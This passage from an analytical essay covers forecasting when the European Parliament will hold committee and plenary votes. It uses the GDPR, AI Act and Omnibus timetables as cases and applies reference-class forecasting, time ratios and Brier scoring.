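Elections put less pressure on negotiators, at least when they are still far off. In 2013 MEPs hoped to agree the GDPR with the Council before the May 2014 elections, but LIBE missed three target dates. Inside Privacy's *Vote on EU Data Protection Regulation Again Postponed* (2013) noted that the bill would not expire automatically with the parliamentary term, so the new Parliament could continue the work. By early 2024 the next elections were only months away. Pinsent Masons identified 22–25 April as the last session before them, and Parliament voted on the AI Act almost six weeks earlier.

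The number of amendments also fits the pattern. The GDPR and the AI Act each drew more than 3,000 and came out of committee about six months late. The Omnibus amendments were numbered only up to 450, and it came out on time. The count is useful for forecasting because it becomes public months before the vote, but it is more a sign of delay than a cause. Members table thousands of amendments when a law is long and they disagree about much of it, and settling those disagreements would take time even if they tabled fewer.

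The Omnibus was also a narrower text. It amended an existing law, and its central question was when certain rules should start. According to European Outdoor Group, the Council's wording of 23 January already included fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament's rapporteurs proposed the same dates. Both institutions also supported a ban on apps that create fake intimate images. Few large disputes remained, but one of them broke up the April session.

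These explanations can't be fully separated, because the Omnibus had a hard deadline but also few amendments and a narrow scope. The best evidence that a vote will keep to its date is probably a deal when the date is a few weeks away, and a deadline that every side would be hurt by missing when it is several months away. The evidence for the claim about deadlines comes almost entirely from one law.

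### How far the sample can be trusted

This is a hand-picked set of well-known digital laws, most of them handled by the same two committees, so it may be a poor guide to votes on farm subsidies or banking rules. The rows are also not independent, because four of them cover the GDPR, a single law with one set of disputes. Its repeated delays should not count as separate evidence.

A more serious problem is that these dates were reported shortly before the votes. The Data Act vote was two weeks away when eco reported its date, and the final committee vote on the Omnibus was less than three weeks away when Agence Europe reported that one. Dates that follow a deal are usually close, and close dates are also easier to keep because there is less time for something to go wrong. Some of the apparent effect of a deal must therefore come from the short wait, but there are too few cases to estimate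 how much.

Figures on the average length of EU lawmaking would not solve this problem, because they measure the time from proposal to adoption, whereas a slip is the gap between an announced date and the actual one. A law can take three years and still meet every announced date. Average durations are more useful for checking a timetable that looks unusually short, but even then the range is wide, as the Omnibus (119 days) and the AI Act (750 days) show.

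The sample also has few dates set far in advance. The table omits two from early 2023 because the sources give the plans but not the outcomes. In January LIBE planned to vote on the regulation against child sexual abuse material on 21 September, almost eight months later. In March the legal affairs committee published a timetable for the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. According to eco, the timetable set a draft report for 3 July, amendments by 14 July, a committee vote on 7 December and a plenary vote on 11–14 December. Each stage had to finish on time for the next to begin, and the plenary session was to open four days after the committee vote. The Council had suspended its technical work on the proposal until the AI Act made progress. Dates set this far ahead are probably the least reliable, so omitting them makes expected dates look more reliable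 than they are.

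## Turning a reported date into probabilities

When a news outlet reports that a committee expects to vote on 26 April, a forecaster needs a probability for that day and for the later dates on which the vote might take place instead. One way to get them is this:

1. Fix which vote the question means and what would count as its taking place.
2. List the steps still open, such as technical meetings, political meetings and opinions from other committees.
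3. List the dates on which the committee could meet.
4. Take a starting probability from similar past votes.
5. Raise or lower it for the steps that remain.
6. Keep some probability for a vote much later, and for no vote at all.
7. Revise the numbers after every meeting, including the ones that negotiators cancel.

The question needs careful wording because a forecast of when Parliament would "back the AI Act" could refer to either of two votes. On 11 May 2023 the European Parliament announced that the committees had adopted a "draft negotiating mandate". Five weeks later the plenary adopted the mandate itself, and Meyer (2023), in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, reported that Parliament had approved "its preferred version of the law".

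The list of possible dates should include more than ordinary committee days, because a forecaster who counted only those would have given the actual date, 11 May, no chance. The European Parliament's *ING2 Special Committee* (2023), the calendar of a committee on foreign interference, lists meetings on 26 April, 4 May, 25 May and 30 May, but none in the week of 11 May, when Parliament was in plenary session. Yet the European Parliament's *The Week Ahead 08 – 14 May 2023* lists two committee votes for that week, one on the AI Act and one on a spyware inquiry.

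### Why people name dates that are too early

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they remember earlier projects running late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They attributed it to planners thinking through the steps of the current project without considering how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Similarly, if a timetable depends on six meetings, and each independently has a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

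In the first study of *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the idea by telephoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average the students expected to finish in 33.9 days but took 55.5, and the second figure excludes four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

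The students' estimates were still informative, since those who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A negotiator's date is probably also useful evidence, but likely to be too early.

In another study, the psychologists asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the students' thoughts were about plans for the task, and only 7% were about past experience.

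### Starting from similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is now called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases and finds out how their outcomes varied. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate toward the class average, further if such estimates predict poorly. If m is the class average, e is the intuitive estimate and r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, the corrected estimate is m + r(e − m). In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000 and r is 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

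They also advised predicting the overrun instead of the total, because projects that look very different may overrun for the same reasons. This is a good reason to compare how far EU votes slipped, and not only how long each law took in total.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known how the other teams fared when making the first guess, but had not used that knowledge.

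British transport planners have applied the method since 2004. Consultants used 172 completed road projects to work out how much to add to a new road's budget. A planner who would accept a 50% risk of overspending should add 15%, and one who would accept only a 20% risk should add 32%. For rail, the additions were 40% and 57%. Flyvbjerg describes how reviewers applied the rail figures to a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter's estimate of about £320 million became £357 million for a 50% risk of overspending and £400 million for a 20% risk. The same logic applies to a vote. A lobbyist who has to be in Brussels on the day needs the most likely date, but a company that would suffer from a late law needs a date by which the vote will probably have happened.

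The evidence that the method improves accuracy is mixed. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure*, found notable improvements in British estimates. But in an experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students who had to connect their past record to a new computer assignment predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while a control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The average error, counting early and late finishes alike, was about the same in both groups, at 1.9 and 1.8 days. Looking at the past removed the students' optimism but didn't help them tell which assignments would run late. A forecaster needs the details of the negotiations to tell whether a particular vote will be late.

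### The objection that dates are tools

Rapporteurs who name an early date to pressure the other groups may know that the date is unlikely, so they aren't making the students' mistake. Flyvbjerg calls the equivalent in construction "strategic misrepresentation", as when a city understates the cost of a railway to win funding. He thinks reference-class forecasting has little to offer people who do this, because they don't want an accurate forecast.

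This objection is a good reason not to expect better dates from rapporteurs, but a weaker reason not to use past slips to correct their dates. An outsider can make that correction without knowing whether the rapporteurs believed the 26 April date, provided that negotiators in the earlier cases had similar reasons to name early dates. If those reasons change, as they did when the 2026 changes to the AI Act faced a legal deadline, past slips become a poor guide.

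Setting a date can also speed up the work. In the computer experiment, students with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, while those with two weeks took 9.1. The students would lose course credit if they missed the deadline. MEPs faced no such penalty, so the effect in Parliament is probably smaller. Still, the AI Act might have taken longer if nobody had named a date in April. A missed target doesn't show that the talks were in serious trouble.

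### Time ratios

The time ratio is the actual wait from the day of a report to the vote, divided by the wait that the report implied. Three reports on the AI Act committee vote give these figures:

| Report | Expected date | Implied wait | Actual wait | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table.Media, 12 February 2023 | 31 March | 47 days | 88 days | 1.9 |
| Table.Media, 12 April 2023 | 26 April | 14 days | 29 days | 2.1 |
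| Euractiv, counted from 28 April 2023 | 11 May | 13 days | 13 days | 1.0 |

For comparison, the ratio was 1.6 (55.5 / 33.9) for the thesis students and about 3.1 for the EU's data protection law in 2013, counting from the presentation of the amendments.

These ratios are not enough to conclude that waits double until there is a deal. Nobody could have calculated the first two before 11 May. On 12 April a forecaster knew only that 59 days had passed since the February report, which had implied a wait of 47, so the ratio for that report would be at least 1.3. Both waits also ended with the same vote, so the two ratios are not independent observations.

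The ratio also depends heavily on the day of the report, because it equals 1 plus the slip divided by the implied wait. For the same 15-day slip from 26 April, the ratio is 2.1 for a report on 12 April and 2.9 for one on 18 April. Applying a ratio of 2 to the report of 28 April would have put the vote on 24 May, almost two weeks too late, because the groups already had a deal by the time of that report. Time ratios are useful for comparing past reports, but multiplying a new wait by an old ratio gives a single date and doesn't show what might change it.

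### A forecast as of 12 April 2023

On 12 April 2023, the committees were due to vote in two weeks, provided the groups reached a deal. The probabilities below are illustrative and based only on information that was public that day.

In similar cases, the committees handling the data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Data Act kept three of the eight expected dates compared earlier. Adding the two dates already missed for the AI Act, October and March, makes three out of ten, or a starting probability of about 30% that an expected date will be kept. This figure is rough because the ten dates come from only four laws.

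According to Mangin, the groups had found compromises on most of the text, but they had no deal and no political meeting planned after 19 April. Suppose the chance of a deal by 19 April was 0.4. A deal would have left a week to finish the text, so suppose the chance of a vote on 26 April given a deal was 0.9, which is perhaps generous. Without a deal, the chance was close to zero. The overall chance of a vote on 26 April is then about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, slightly above the starting figure.

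Most of the remaining 64% belongs in the next few months, because the groups were meeting often and wanted to start talks with the Council. But Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. That is a reason to keep some probability for dates that seem far-fetched.

| Committee vote | Forecast on 12 April | After the cancelled meeting of 19 April |
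|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 36% | 0% |
| 27 April to 12 May | 20% | 31% |
| 13 to 31 May | 18% | 28% |
| June or July | 18% | 28% |
| August to December | 5% | 8% |
| 2024 or later, or never | 3% | 5% |

The last column removes 26 April and divides every other probability by 0.64 so that they add up to 100% again. This update is right if the cancellation changed only the chance of a vote on 26 April. But technical work continued, and several groups soon called 11 May realistic, so a forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability for the period to 12 May from 31% to about 60%, and then to 95% after the deal of 27 April.

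### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, set out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

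The committees did not vote on 26 April. The forecast of 36% therefore scores 0.36² = 0.13, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81. If they had voted that day, the scores would have been 0.41 and 0.01.

One vote isn't enough to tell which forecaster has the better method, and a modest 36% is easy to choose once the outcome is known. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. By this measure, 36% was the better forecast if the true chance was below 63%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. That seems likely, given the record of missed dates and the lack of a deal.

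The score can also cover the whole range of dates by adding up the squared errors for all six periods. A perfect score is still 0, but the worst is now 2. The 12 April forecast scores 0.84 because it gave only 20% to the second period, when the vote took place. A forecaster who put 90% on 26 April would score 1.62, even with the other 10% on the correct period. The more cautious 12 April forecast did better, but its score was still not good because it put too little probability on the first weeks after the target.

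### What the forecasting platforms asked

Three questions on public forecasting sites covered dates in the AI Act's progress, though not the committee vote.

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, opened the most relevant question, *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), on 3 June 2023 with a deadline of 16 June. The 33 forecasters gave a final probability of 62%, and the question resolved "yes" after the plenary vote of 14 June, for a Brier score of 0.14. Under the site's logarithmic scoring rule, the community's score of 36.6 for the whole period corresponds to an average probability of roughly 64%, so the final figure was not a sudden drop.

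In hindsight 62% looks too low. The groups had a deal, the committees had adopted it by a large majority, and Parliament had announced the vote for the session of 12–15 June. The forecasters may have worried that a vote delayed past that session would also miss the 16 June deadline. But they may also have given too much weight to the earlier delays.

*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021), also on Metaculus, was the oldest question and opened in December 2021. It resolved to 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave its final approval. The community's closing estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days late, but it was made when most of the procedure was over, so it is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the date in 2021.

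On Good Judgment Open, another public site, *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) covered the last formal step, publication in the EU's official journal, with a deadline of 25 May 2024. The 40 forecasters' final probability was 16%. The law was not published in time, which gave them a Brier score of 0.03. Parliament had held its final vote a month earlier than planned, but the Council approved the law only four days before the deadline, so the early vote did not lead to early publication.

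### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to confuse the committee vote with the plenary vote, and it can ruin a forecast. On 12 April, the committee vote was expected 35 days before the plenary vote. Someone who mistook 31 May, the expected plenary date, for the committee's date would have thought negotiators had five more weeks to reach a deal, when they were aiming for one within days.

Another error is to treat a target date as a scheduled one. The April vote depended on a breakthrough that "some negotiators had hoped" for, according to Wallace, and 11 May was also initially a target for an internal agreement.

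Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the chance of a vote on 26 April starts at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and a report naming that date doubles the odds, raising the chance to 50%. A second, independent report of equal quality would double the odds again and raise the chance to 67%. But if both journalists spoke to the same rapporteur, the second report adds almost no new evidence, and the chance should stay near 50%.

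The opposite error is to keep adding delay out of habit after negotiators have reached a deal. Outsiders seem prone to this. Buehler and colleagues asked a separate group of students to predict when others would finish the computer assignment. These observers expected it to take 8.5 days on average, but it took 6.8. They were more pessimistic than the students doing the work but no more accurate.

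Doubling the wait implied by a reported date, as the delays of early 2023 seemed to suggest, would have put the AI Act's final plenary vote in June 2024, almost three months too late. In February 2024, after the deal with the Council, Akin Gump's *Final EU AI Act Text Gets Crucial Nod from EU Countries* (2024) gave 10 April as the date of the vote. That implied a wait of 57 days from 13 February, when the committees approved the text. Parliament voted on 13 March, after 29 days, for a time ratio of 0.5.
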